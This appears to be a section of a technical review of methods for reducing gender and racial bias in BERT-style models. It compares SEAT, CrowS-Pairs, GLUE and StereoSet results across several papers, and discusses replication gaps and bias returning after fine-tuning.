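The trade-off between reducing bias and preserving language ability, which Guo and colleagues observed with more group words, also applies to more training steps and more prompts. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures how closely a model's representations link groups to concepts, and with enough training they could bring the score very close to zero. They do not publish figures showing how much language ability the model loses for each reduction in bias.

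Each additional prompt or pair of group words adds to the loss another comparison in which the predictions should match. With a few comparisons, the model can adjust a few associations, such as the one between "he" and "manager", but with many, the easiest solution may be to pay less attention to gender altogether. That would lower the loss, but the model also needs gender to fill the blank in "The woman finished [blank] shift" with "her".

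Lan and colleagues varied both the number of prompts and the share of the collected words that HEIMAT used. With 20,000 prompts, BERT's overall bias score on CrowS-Pairs was 55.35% using a quarter of the words and 51.86% using all of them. With 5,000 prompts and a quarter of the words, the score was 61.21%, slightly worse than before debiasing. More data clearly reduced bias, yet HEIMAT's average on language-understanding tasks barely fell even at the largest setting. The number of prompts alone may therefore be a poor guide to the damage to language understanding, which could also depend on what the prompts contain.

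As for when to stop, Guo and colleagues recommend only "appropriate fine-tuning" that balances the two aims. A more definite rule would track bias and language ability during training. Every 50 steps, for example, a researcher could measure the JSD on prompts outside the training pool and test how often the model correctly predicts hidden words in ordinary text. These invented figures show how the rule would work:

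| Training steps | JSD on new prompts | Hidden words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 60.0% |
| 50 | 0.070 | 59.8% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 59.3% |
| 150 | 0.040 | 57.9% |
| 200 | 0.038 | 54.6% |

A researcher who had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy would choose the model saved after 100 steps. Another 100 steps would reduce the JSD only slightly and lower accuracy by almost five points, but a researcher who looked only at the JSD would choose the model at 200 steps.

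Readable prompts and group words not used in training would be a better test than a random part of the 500 prompts. Many of the 500 share a beginning, so near-copies could end up in both training and testing, which would make the correction look more general than it is. The ordinary text should include sentences in which gender matters, since a model that had stopped using gender might still do well on the rest.

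SEAT and CrowS-Pairs are best left for the final evaluation. If a researcher saved ten versions of a model and published the one with the best SEAT score, that score would probably reflect some luck along with any real improvement. Auto-Debias can train without an external corpus, but checking whether training has gone too far and harmed the model's language ability requires an outside collection of ordinary sentences.

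## Measuring whether the bias has fallen

A low equalizing loss shows that a model's predictions agree on the training prompts. Guo and colleagues used two published tests to find out whether the model had also become less biased on other text. SEAT compares the vectors a model computes for whole sentences, while CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities it gives to words. Shi and colleagues used only SEAT.

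### How SEAT works

SEAT extends Caliskan and colleagues' 2017 test for word embeddings, which imitates a psychological test of people's implicit associations. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put the words from the older test into simple templates that add as little meaning as possible. One test for racial bias uses sentences such as "This is Adam." and "Jamel is here." for the two groups, and "This is a friend." and "This is evil." for pleasant and unpleasant concepts. The model shows bias if its vectors for one group's sentences are closer to those for the pleasant sentences than the other group's are.

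Let X and Y be the sentences about two groups, and A and B the sentences about two concepts. For a single sentence w, the program calculates how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose A is about careers, B is about family, and the values of s are 0.10 for "This is John.", 0.06 for "This is Paul.", 0.02 for "This is Lisa." and −0.02 for "This is Amy." The male average is 0.08, the female average is 0, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.0516. The effect size is therefore 0.08 / 0.0516 ≈ 1.55, which means a strong association between men and careers.

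If debiasing reduced all four values to a tenth of their size, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the effect size would still be 1.55. SEAT therefore measures how consistently the groups differ, not how large the difference is. With groups of equal size, the effect size always lies between −2 and 2.

A negative effect size means the association runs the other way. Debiasing papers usually average the absolute values over several tests so opposite biases don't cancel out. May and colleagues also calculate a p-value by randomly reassigning the sentences to X and Y and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

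Guo and colleagues used these tests:

| Test | Groups | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Male and female names | Career and family |
| 6b | Male and female terms | Career and family |
| 7 | Male and female terms | Math and arts |
| 7b | Male and female names | Math and arts |
| 8 | Male and female terms | Science and arts |
| 8b | Male and female names | Science and arts |
| 3, 4, 5 | European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant |
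| 3b, 5b | European American and African American terms | Pleasant and unpleasant |

"Terms" are words for the groups themselves, such as "man" and "woman". Tests 3, 4 and 5 differ in their word lists. Test 3 has more pleasant and unpleasant words than test 4, and test 4 has more names than test 5.

### How CrowS-Pairs works

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built *CrowS-Pairs* by paying workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, an important discovery is "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", with "male" replacing "female" in the other sentence. The collection has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including 262 about gender and 516 about race.

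To score a sentence, the program hides the words that both versions share, one at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct words:

score(S) = Σ log P(u | all the other words in S)

The sum runs over the shared words u. The program never hides the words that differ, such as "female" and "male". If it did, a sentence about John could score higher than one about Shaniqua just because "John" is a more common name. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the higher score, and the ideal is 50%.

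This percentage doesn't reflect the size of each preference. A pair scored −30.00 and −30.01 counts the same as a pair scored −20 and −30. Nangia and colleagues also plotted the size of the preferences, but Guo and colleagues report only percentages.

In some pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group states a stereotype, as in the astrophysicist example. In others, it contradicts one, so the sentence about the advantaged group is the more stereotyped of the two. The percentages Guo and colleagues report imply that the gender set has 159 pairs of the first type and 103 of the second.

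### Results for Auto-Debias

All the average SEAT scores that Guo and colleagues report improved:

| Model | Gender SEAT | Race SEAT | Gender CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 57.63% → 54.92% |
| ALBERT | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.46 → 0.17 | 56.87% → 47.86% |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 → 0.20 | Not tested | 54.96% → 49.77% |

About 95% of the reduction in BERT's average came from three tests. Test 6 fell from 0.48 to 0.09, test 8 from 0.40 to 0.06 and test 8b from 0.64 to 0.16. The math tests barely changed, with test 7 going from 0.25 to 0.23 and test 7b from 0.25 to 0.28.

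Racial bias in BERT fell by less, and it got worse on one of the five tests. The score on Test 3 went from −0.10, a slight association of African American names with pleasant words, to 0.25 in favour of European American names.

BERT's improvement of 2.7 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs amounts to about seven of the 262 pairs. If the pairs were a random sample of possible sentences, a single score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so any score from 44% to 56% would be compatible with no preference. A before-and-after comparison on the same pairs can be more precise, but it requires knowing how many pairs changed in each direction, which Guo and colleagues do not report.

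ALBERT's score fell from 56.87% to 47.86%, past the ideal of 50%. On the pairs that state a stereotype, it fell from 54.72% to 43.58%, ending further from 50% than it started.

Before debiasing, RoBERTa's overall score of 54.96% combined 62.89% on the pairs that state a stereotype with 42.72% on those that contradict one. If the disadvantaged group in the gender pairs is usually women, both figures suggest that RoBERTa generally preferred sentences about women, a pattern that can't be seen in the overall score. After debiasing, the figures were 53.53% and 44.08%, so most of that preference disappeared on the first type of pair but not on the second.

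### Results for General Phrase Debiaser

Shi and colleagues report that average gender scores on SEAT fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for BERT, from 0.72 to 0.16 for ALBERT and from 0.79 to 0.52 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT still scored 0.99 on test 7b, which links male and female names to math and arts. Scores on test 6b, which covers career and family terms, got worse in all three models, most clearly in ALBERT, where they rose from 0.02 to 0.30.

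The four tests on academic subjects matter most for the claim that phrases work better than single words. On BERT, General Phrase Debiaser averages about 0.15 on these tests, compared with 0.27 for Auto-Debias in the figures from Shi and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues' own figures for Auto-Debias average 0.18, which makes the advantage much smaller. FairFil, which passes sentence vectors through an added filter, averages 0.16 without using phrases.

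Differences of this size may be due to chance. In Meade and colleagues' SEAT gender tests, no positive effect size below 0.45 was statistically significant at the 1% level. By that standard, only two of Guo and colleagues' six scores for untreated BERT, 0.48 and 0.64, would be clear evidence of bias. A difference between averages of 0.14 and 0.12 is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Scores for earlier techniques

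The table gives gender results for BERT from three papers. SEAT scores are averages of absolute effect sizes, and a dash means the paper has no result.

| Technique | SEAT, Guo and colleagues | SEAT, Meade and colleagues | SEAT, Li and colleagues | CrowS-Pairs, Meade and colleagues | CrowS-Pairs, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 57.25% | 57.86% |
| CDA | 0.25 | 0.722 | 0.477 | 56.11% | 55.35% |
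| Increased dropout | 0.42 | 0.765 | 0.642 | 55.34% | 55.35% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.26 | 0.434 | 0.436 | 52.29% | 42.14% |
| INLP | – | 0.204 | 0.457 | 51.15% | 50.94% |
| FairFil | 0.15 | – | 0.471 | – | 62.89% |
| Context-Debias | 0.53 | – | – | – | – |
| Self-Debias | – | – | – | 52.29% | – |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | – | 0.671 | – | 52.83% |

Guo and colleagues present their column of scores as a ranking, with Auto-Debias first, but the scores come from different kinds of experiment. They copied the results for Sent-Debias, Context-Debias and FairFil from the original papers, and the Context-Debias average covers only three of the six tests. For CDA and dropout, they tested models released by Webster and colleagues, whose experiments used the large version of BERT. The untreated score of 0.35 is for the base version, so it may not be the right comparison for CDA and dropout.

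The other columns show how much results can change when someone else repeats the work. FairFil went from 0.15 in its original paper to 0.471 when Li and colleagues ran it. CDA improved SEAT scores in one study and worsened them in another. INLP scored 0.204 for Meade and colleagues but 0.457 for Li and colleagues, who used Meade's implementation.

Earlier techniques did little for racial bias. In Meade and colleagues' tests, dropout improved BERT's average racial SEAT score the most, from 0.620 to 0.554, while INLP worsened it to 0.639. On CrowS-Pairs, INLP increased the race score from 62.33% to 67.96%, while Self-Debias and CDA both lowered it to 56.70%.

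### Later runs of Auto-Debias

Three later papers give new SEAT results for Auto-Debias on BERT:

| Source | Gender SEAT, untreated | Gender SEAT, debiased | Race SEAT, debiased | Gender CrowS-Pairs, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 54.92% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 0.621 | 0.671 | – | 52.83% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | – | 0.31 | 0.77 | 46.85% |

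The result from Li and colleagues is the most damaging. They used the original authors' code and the same version of BERT, yet the average SEAT score rose by 8%, whereas Guo and colleagues had reported a 60% fall. The individual tests are more informative than the averages:

| Test | Guo: untreated | Guo: debiased | Shi: debiased | Li: untreated | Li: debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (career, names) | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.932 | 0.373 |
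| 6b (career, terms) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.090 | −0.056 |
| 7 (math, terms) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.124 | 0.745 |
| 7b (math, names) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.937 | 1.175 |
| 8 (science, terms) | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.783 | 0.856 |
| 8b (science, names) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.858 | 0.823 |

All three papers found a large improvement on test 6, about careers, and no real improvement on the math tests, where measured bias even rose in the later runs. This fits the method, since its stereotype words for gender are mostly professions. The papers disagree mainly on science, where Guo and colleagues and Shi and colleagues report large reductions and Li and colleagues found almost no change.

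Gandhi and colleagues give no score for untreated BERT, so their figures are harder to interpret. After ordinary fine-tuning on their data, BERT scored 0.62 for both gender and race, the same as Meade and colleagues' untreated model. Compared with the fine-tuned model, Auto-Debias halved the gender score and increased the race score. Gandhi and colleagues trained each model only once, so the increase for race could be due to chance.

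The CrowS-Pairs results of Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues agree better than they first appear to. Every gender score that Li and colleagues measured themselves corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 159 (52.83%, for example, is 84 pairs), so they seem to have used only the pairs that state a stereotype. On those pairs, Guo and colleagues report 52.64% for debiased BERT, almost the same as 52.83%. Gandhi and colleagues' 46.85% doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of either 159 or 262, so they may have selected different pairs or averaged differently.

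Lan and colleagues report the same gender score for Auto-Debias as Guo and colleagues to two decimal places (54.92%), so they probably copied the figure instead of measuring it independently.

### Why the untreated scores differ

A debiasing result depends on the untreated model's score, and the papers also report different values for that. Untreated BERT has an average gender score of 0.35 or about 0.62, depending on the paper, and untreated ALBERT has 0.28, 0.623 or 0.72. On test 6 alone, May and colleagues reported 0.08 for BERT, Guo and colleagues reported 0.48, and Meade and colleagues reported 0.931.

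Different model versions explain some of this. May and colleagues used the large version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, while the later papers used the base version that ignores them. Guo and colleagues used the large version of ALBERT in their gender experiments, Meade and colleagues used the base version, and Shi and colleagues did not specify one.

But scores also differ between papers that name the same version of a model. Guo and colleagues and Meade and colleagues both tested the base versions of ALBERT and RoBERTa for racial bias. On the five tests the papers share, ALBERT averages 0.46 in Guo and colleagues' paper and 0.69 in Meade and colleagues', and RoBERTa averages 0.05 and 0.32. Guo and colleagues left RoBERTa out of their race experiment, but might have included it if it had averaged 0.32.

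The choice of sentence vector is a more likely cause. BERT produces one vector for each token, and researchers must turn these into a single vector for the sentence. May and colleagues used the vector of a special token placed at the start of every text, as did *IndiBias* (2024), a study of bias in the Indian context. *MABEL* (2022), which introduced another debiasing method, passed that vector through one more layer of the network. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) describes SEAT as averaging the vectors of all the tokens. Meade and colleagues also used averages, at least for INLP and Sent-Debias.

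Averaging the vectors in "This is John." gives "this" and "is" as much weight as "John", so sentences with different names are likely to have similar averages. But the effect size divides by the standard deviation, so even tiny differences can produce a high score if they are consistent.

The evaluation code may matter as well. Li and colleagues' six scores for untreated BERT match those of Meade and colleagues to within 0.001, so both groups probably used the same code. Both papers print an effect size formula that divides by the standard deviation of the values for A and B, instead of those for X and Y as in May and colleagues' original. This would generally give a different effect size, but it could be a misprint, and the code may still use the original formula.

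Guo and colleagues released their debiased models and evaluation scripts. Running one of those models through both sets of code would show whether the gap between 0.14 and 0.671 comes mainly from measurement or from training. None of the later papers reports doing this. Until someone does, comparing an untreated model with a debiased one is useful only if both scores come from the same paper.

### Overlap between training and testing

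General Phrase Debiaser shares a lot with SEAT, the test used to evaluate it. Its phrase filter uses SEAT's templates and, like SEAT, compares sentence vectors by cosine similarity. Its four topics are the subjects of SEAT's gender tests, apart from family.

This differs from training on the test itself, because the equalizing loss compares predictions for blanks and never uses the SEAT sentences. But Shi and colleagues chose which topics to debias and then tested almost exactly those topics. The overlap would be even greater if the filter's seed words included words from the SEAT lists. The scores show how well the method works on its intended targets, but not whether it would reduce bias about other topics, such as law or medicine.

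Auto-Debias has less overlap, so its results roughly test whether the correction extends to new group words. For race, it trained on terms such as "black" and "caucasian" but not on personal names. BERT's scores on the two SEAT tests that use such terms fell by about half, from 0.37 to 0.19 and from 0.34 to 0.17. Its average score on the three tests that use names rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. BERT's entire improvement on race therefore came from tests that use the kind of words used in training.

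ALBERT does better on the same check, with its average on the tests with names falling from 0.51 to 0.18. BERT's gender scores fell by similar proportions on the tests with names and those with terms. The correction can therefore extend beyond the training words, although it did not for race in BERT.

CrowS-Pairs is a more independent test of both methods because crowdworkers wrote full sentences for it without using the SEAT templates or word lists. Shi and colleagues do not report a CrowS-Pairs result for General Phrase Debiaser.

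### Criticisms of SEAT

May and colleagues doubted their own test. They expected math and science to be associated with men about equally strongly, since both tests contrast a technical subject with the arts. But for BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for math and 0.14 for science. GPT showed the opposite pattern, with 0.89 for math and 0.0001 for science.

Tests for racial bias in ELMo, an older language model, also gave an odd result. The test with the fewest words gave the strongest evidence of bias, even though more words should make a real association easier to find. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor way to compare sentence vectors from recent models. They warn that a bias found by SEAT may not extend beyond the specific words and sentences in the test.

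A low score also does not prove that a model is fair, since, as May and colleagues stress, SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Meade and colleagues found no significant gender bias in GPT-2 with any of the six tests, and they took this as a reason to question SEAT's reliability rather than as evidence that GPT-2 was unbiased.

SEAT is still useful because it tests the vectors that later systems build on. A test of word predictions could miss a bias that those systems would inherit.

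### Criticisms of CrowS-Pairs

Some CrowS-Pairs items are faulty. Nangia and colleagues found 23 pairs like "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", where it is unclear what a preference for either sentence would mean. They also asked new workers to check 100 randomly chosen pairs, and the workers judged 80% of them valid. Invalid pairs make a biased model look fairer than it is if the model chooses between their sentences at random. If it did so on the invalid 20% and preferred the stereotype in 60% of the valid pairs, its overall score would be 58%.

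Other items describe differences that a model should perhaps keep. In one pair, a rider named either DeShawn or Hunter clutches the reins after seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a typically African American name has more reason to be alarmed, but they believe such cases are infrequent.

The CrowS-Pairs paper defends its dataset by noting that workers judged only 62% of a comparable sample from StereoSet valid, but it also warns against using a good score to claim that a model is free of bias. Gandhi and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs because so many other studies do, although they cite a 2021 study by Blodgett and colleagues that found further problems with it, including noisy data and sentences that miss the relevant attribute.

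Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to debiasing. Meade and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Aribandi and colleagues in which pretraining the same kind of model repeatedly gave noticeably different results. Small categories make scores vary more. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, and in one of Meade and colleagues' tests, Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.86% to 35.24%.

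Researchers also score the pairs differently. One pair contrasts "John ran into his old football friend" with a version that uses "Shaniqua" and "her". The original method, from Nangia and colleagues, compares the probabilities of the words the two sentences share, such as "football". Meade and colleagues were concerned about that method's calibration, so they hide the words that differ, here the names and pronouns, and compare their probabilities instead. A name's frequency can therefore affect the score, which the original method was designed to avoid. For untreated BERT, the original method gives a race score of 58.1% and the newer one gives 62.33%.

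*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises the use of nearly identical sentences because it isolates the effect of the social group mentioned, but says that short, separate sentences cannot capture bias that develops over a longer text. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet reflect stereotypes common in the United States, and that a model may still be biased in ways neither covers.

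### How well the tests agree

A method can do well on one test and badly on another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Auto-Debias made BERT's average gender score on SEAT slightly worse but brought its CrowS-Pairs score closer to 50%. FairFil improved the SEAT score but moved the CrowS-Pairs score further from 50%, to 62.89%.

Li and colleagues themselves ran seven debiasing methods on BERT, including their own. The methods' rankings by SEAT score and by distance from 50% on CrowS-Pairs have a correlation of about 0.13, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, but Gandhi and colleagues' results for race show a similar conflict. Of the five methods they compared, Auto-Debias came fourth on SEAT, with 0.77, and first on CrowS-Pairs, with 47.51%.

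The tests are likely to disagree somewhat because they examine different parts of a model. Auto-Debias trains the model's word predictions, which CrowS-Pairs measures, and affects the sentence vectors only indirectly. FairFil trains a filter for sentence vectors, which SEAT measures, and does not directly target word predictions. Gandhi and colleagues blame current tests for inconsistent results across techniques and call for a measure that does not depend on the debiasing method.

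## Checking language ability and whether the bias returns

Debiasing can damage a model's general language ability, and the bias may return when the model is fine-tuned for a new task. GLUE and StereoSet are the usual tests of language ability. To check whether bias returns, researchers fine-tune the debiased model on another task and measure the bias again.

### GLUE results

GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. For each task, researchers add a small output layer to the model, train the whole network on labeled examples and score it on new ones. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for BERT before and after two kinds of debiasing.

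| Task | What the model must do | BERT | Auto-Debias | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.78 | 57.01 | 55.72 |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 84.76 | 84.91 | 84.85 |
| MRPC | Recognise paraphrases | 89.54 | 88.54 | 88.33 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 91.51 | 91.65 | 91.84 |
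| QQP | Recognise questions with the same meaning | 88.06 | 87.92 | 87.43 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 64.62 | 64.62 | 64.98 |
| SST-2 | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 93.35 | 92.89 | 93.12 |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | 88.24 | 88.43 | 88.55 |
| WNLI | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 56.34 | 40.85 | 50.70 |
| Average | | 79.24 | 77.42 | 78.39 |

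Nearly all of the fall in Auto-Debias's average comes from WNLI. Without that task, the averages are 82.11 for BERT and 82.00 for Auto-Debias. A lower WNLI score is also weak evidence that debiasing damaged the model, because the development set has only 71 items. BERT scored 56.34% before debiasing, exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about the task that debiasing could remove.

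Guo and colleagues conclude from their own GLUE tests that Auto-Debias does not reduce a model's understanding. The debiased models matched the base models on most tasks, except that RoBERTa's score on CoLA fell from 0.52 to 0.46 and ALBERT's score on WNLI fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Shi and colleagues report small drops for General Phrase Debiaser, such as from 0.59 to 0.56 for BERT on CoLA.

CoLA scores are correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They vary a lot between experiments, so a drop of 0.03 is weak evidence of damage. On a scale where 100 is perfect, *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports 57.6 for untreated BERT, 52.9 after Auto-Debias for gender and 59.6 after Auto-Debias for race.

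GLUE can also make a method look worse than it is. In Li and colleagues' tests, CDA and increased dropout averaged only 62.77 and 63.50, but training probably failed on three of the tasks. On each of MRPC, RTE and WNLI, both methods got the same score, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Meade and colleagues also found that these methods barely changed GLUE scores.

### StereoSet and its combined score

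StereoSet tests language ability and stereotyping together, without training the model on a task. Each item has a stereotyped answer, an answer that goes against the stereotype and one that makes no sense. An invented example is "My aunt works as a [blank]", with the answers "nurse", "pilot" and "puddle". In some items, the answers are whole sentences, and the model must choose which one follows the text. The items cover gender, profession, race and religion.

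The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful answer to the meaningless one, so the ideal is 100. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the opposite answer, and the ideal is 50. The Idealized Context Association Test score (ICAT) combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Gandhi and colleagues measured an LMS of 63.71 and an SS of 53.16 for Auto-Debias on BERT. ICAT uses the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, which here is 46.84, so the score is 63.71 × 46.84 / 50 = 59.68. A model with perfect language ability and no preference would score 100, and one that always chose the stereotype would score 0.

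| Source | Model | LMS | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untreated BERT | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 |
| Li and colleagues | Auto-Debias | 81.76 | 57.33 | 69.78 |
| Li and colleagues | FairFil | 48.78 | 46.44 | 45.31 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | BERT after ordinary fine-tuning | 83.78 | 59.15 | 68.44 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Auto-Debias | 63.71 | 53.16 | 59.68 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Causal-Debias | 74.85 | 52.91 | 70.49 |
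| Gandhi and colleagues | RobustDebias | 85.35 | 52.25 | 81.51 |

Li and colleagues found that Auto-Debias slightly reduced language ability but improved the combined score. Gandhi and colleagues found that language ability fell by about 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which made the combined score worse. Their results rely on one training run per model. They also report only one StereoSet result for Auto-Debias, which may describe only one of its models, because the method produces separate models for gender and race.

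Over-tuning could explain the larger drop, since the equalizing loss contains nothing that rewards good predictions. Li and colleagues' experiments with their method, CCPA, show how much such a reward can matter. CCPA makes the vectors of sentences with opposite group words more alike, while also training BERT to predict hidden words. In a simplified version of CCPA, training without hidden words reduced the LMS from 81.32 to 61.85.

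Newer debiasing methods can also weaken language ability. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that BiasEdit, which edits a model's parameters, reduced bias on several datasets but significantly lowered the language modeling score (LMS) of every model tested.

### How damage can look like fairness

A model that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, because it chooses the stereotype half the time. Its LMS is also 50, so its ICAT is 50. FairFil's scores of 48.78 and 46.44 are close to 50. In Li and colleagues' tests, BERT with FairFil barely distinguished meaningful answers from nonsense, yet its GLUE average was within a point of untreated BERT's.

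GLUE can miss this kind of damage because the model trains again for every task. MNLI alone has about 390,000 training examples, enough to repair much of the damage from debiasing. GLUE also replaces the output layer that BERT uses to predict hidden words, so it can't detect damage confined to that layer. Such damage would matter to someone who uses BERT to fill in blanks, though perhaps not to someone who wants a sentiment classifier.

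Damage to BERT's language ability alone could account for nearly all of the apparent improvement from Auto-Debias in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Suppose debiasing left BERT's stereotypes unchanged but made some of its choices random. About 59% of the choices would have to be random to lower the LMS from 83.78 to 63.71. That would also lower the stereotype score from 59.15 to about 53.7, close to the measured 53.16.

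Li and colleagues' result passes the same check. Making only 7% of the choices random would account for their smaller drop in LMS, and would lower the stereotype score from 60.28 to about 59.6. The measured score was 57.33, so random choices would not explain most of the improvement. Real damage to a model's language ability is unlikely to be purely random, but the calculation shows why a stereotype score means little without the language modeling score.

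### Auto-Debias after further training

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the correction from Auto-Debias lasts. They fine-tuned debiased and untreated models on SST-2, CoLA and QNLI, then measured bias with SEAT, where the ideal score is 0. Yi Yang, who helped develop Auto-Debias, also co-wrote this paper, which reports results unfavorable to the method.

| Bias and model | Version | Before | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
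|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | Untreated | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| | Causal-Debias | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Race, BERT | Untreated | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | Auto-Debias | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| | Causal-Debias | – | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Race, ALBERT | Untreated | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| | Auto-Debias | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
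| | Causal-Debias | – | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Measured bias rose after fine-tuning in all nine tests of Auto-Debias. After the same fine-tuning, the Auto-Debias model was less biased than the untreated model in only two of the nine tests, and in one of those the difference was 0.01.

The results on CrowS-Pairs are similar. After training on SST-2, untreated BERT's score improved from 57.25% to 53.18%, while the Auto-Debias version's score fell from 54.92% to 44.96%, about as far below 50% as it had been above.

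Fine-tuning often reduced the bias of untreated models, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning can itself reduce bias. They suggest that combining it with earlier debiasing introduces new bias, but they do not isolate the cause. Many of these SEAT differences are small enough to be noise, even though each figure after fine-tuning averages five runs. The results give little reason to expect that Auto-Debias makes a later classifier fairer, though they do not prove that it makes one worse.

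### Results for other debiasing methods

SEAT and CrowS-Pairs measure a model's internal associations. A job applicant is affected by the finished system's decisions, so other researchers have measured bias in the tasks models are used for.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested seven masked language models, both untreated and after debiasing with Context-Debias, CDA or increased dropout. They did not include Auto-Debias. They tested the models on predicting people's occupations from their biographies, rating the similarity of two sentences, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For occupations, the bias score was the difference between the share of men's biographies and the share of women's biographies that the model classified correctly, averaged over 28 jobs.

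All three debiasing methods reduced bias on tests of word predictions. On the downstream tasks, they reduced bias for sentence similarity but tended to increase it for the other two. Kaneko and colleagues then measured bias in two of the models every 500 steps during fine-tuning, up to step 5,500. Bias rose on every task, and the effect of debiasing gradually faded.

Bias also rose in the untreated models. Part of that rise is expected in any model learning a task, because at the start of training a classifier is so inaccurate that it makes similar mistakes for everyone. It is therefore fairer to compare debiased and untreated models at the same training step. In several cases, the debiased model was more biased than the untreated one even early in training.

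Bias tests based on word predictions also poorly predicted bias in the tasks. Kaneko and colleagues compared three such tests with the three task scores across the 28 versions of the models. After fine-tuning, only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant, and it was modest (0.38).

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with one test and a much less favourable one with another. They applied CDA and increased dropout to BERT and GPT-2, then trained the models to detect toxic comments. One dataset, Jigsaw, contains Wikipedia comments. The other, RtGender, contains posts from sites such as Facebook and Reddit, labeled with the author's gender. The CrowS-Pairs scores for BERT were:

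| Version | No task training | After Jigsaw | After RtGender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.25% | 51.91% | 56.11% |
| CDA | 55.34% | 42.37% | 47.71% |
| Increased dropout | 55.73% | 48.09% | 41.98% |

The ideal score is 50%, but Jeoung and Diesner treat lower scores as better and conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the effect of debiasing. Two of the four debiased models ended further from 50% than they began. The CDA model went from 5.3 points above 50% to 7.6 below after fine-tuning on Jigsaw, and the dropout model went from 5.7 above to 8.0 below after fine-tuning on RtGender.

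On SEAT, the CDA version got much worse after RtGender. Its average over the six gender tests rose from 0.55 to 1.06, while untreated BERT's fell from 0.62 to 0.16. On test 6, about careers, the CDA version scored 1.963, almost the maximum of 2. It also learned the task far better than untreated BERT, with an accuracy of 74.7% compared with 57.0%, so it may have learned more of the data's gender associations too.

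Some corrections do seem to last. In Li and colleagues' occupation results, the gap between men and women was 1.189 percentage points for untreated BERT, 0.599 for MABEL and 0.544 for their own CCPA. CCPA's overall accuracy was slightly higher than BERT's. However, an average gap can hide errors that favour men in one occupation and women in another. A measure that stops these errors from cancelling out improved less, from 0.144 to 0.121.

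### Why the bias returns

Training data for a new task can teach a model bias through its text, as in a biography collection where most surgeons are men, or through its labels, even when the text is harmless. Kaneko and colleagues give the example of "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking". Neither sentence expresses a stereotype, but a label stating that the second follows from the first teaches the model that nurses are women.

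All three training sets contained more masculine than feminine words, by about 1.6 to 1 for sentence similarity, 1.7 to 1 for occupations and 2.5 to 1 for inference. The increase in the debiased models' bias followed the same order. But the similarity task also has only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for occupations and 392,700 for inference, so the models had less time to relearn bias.

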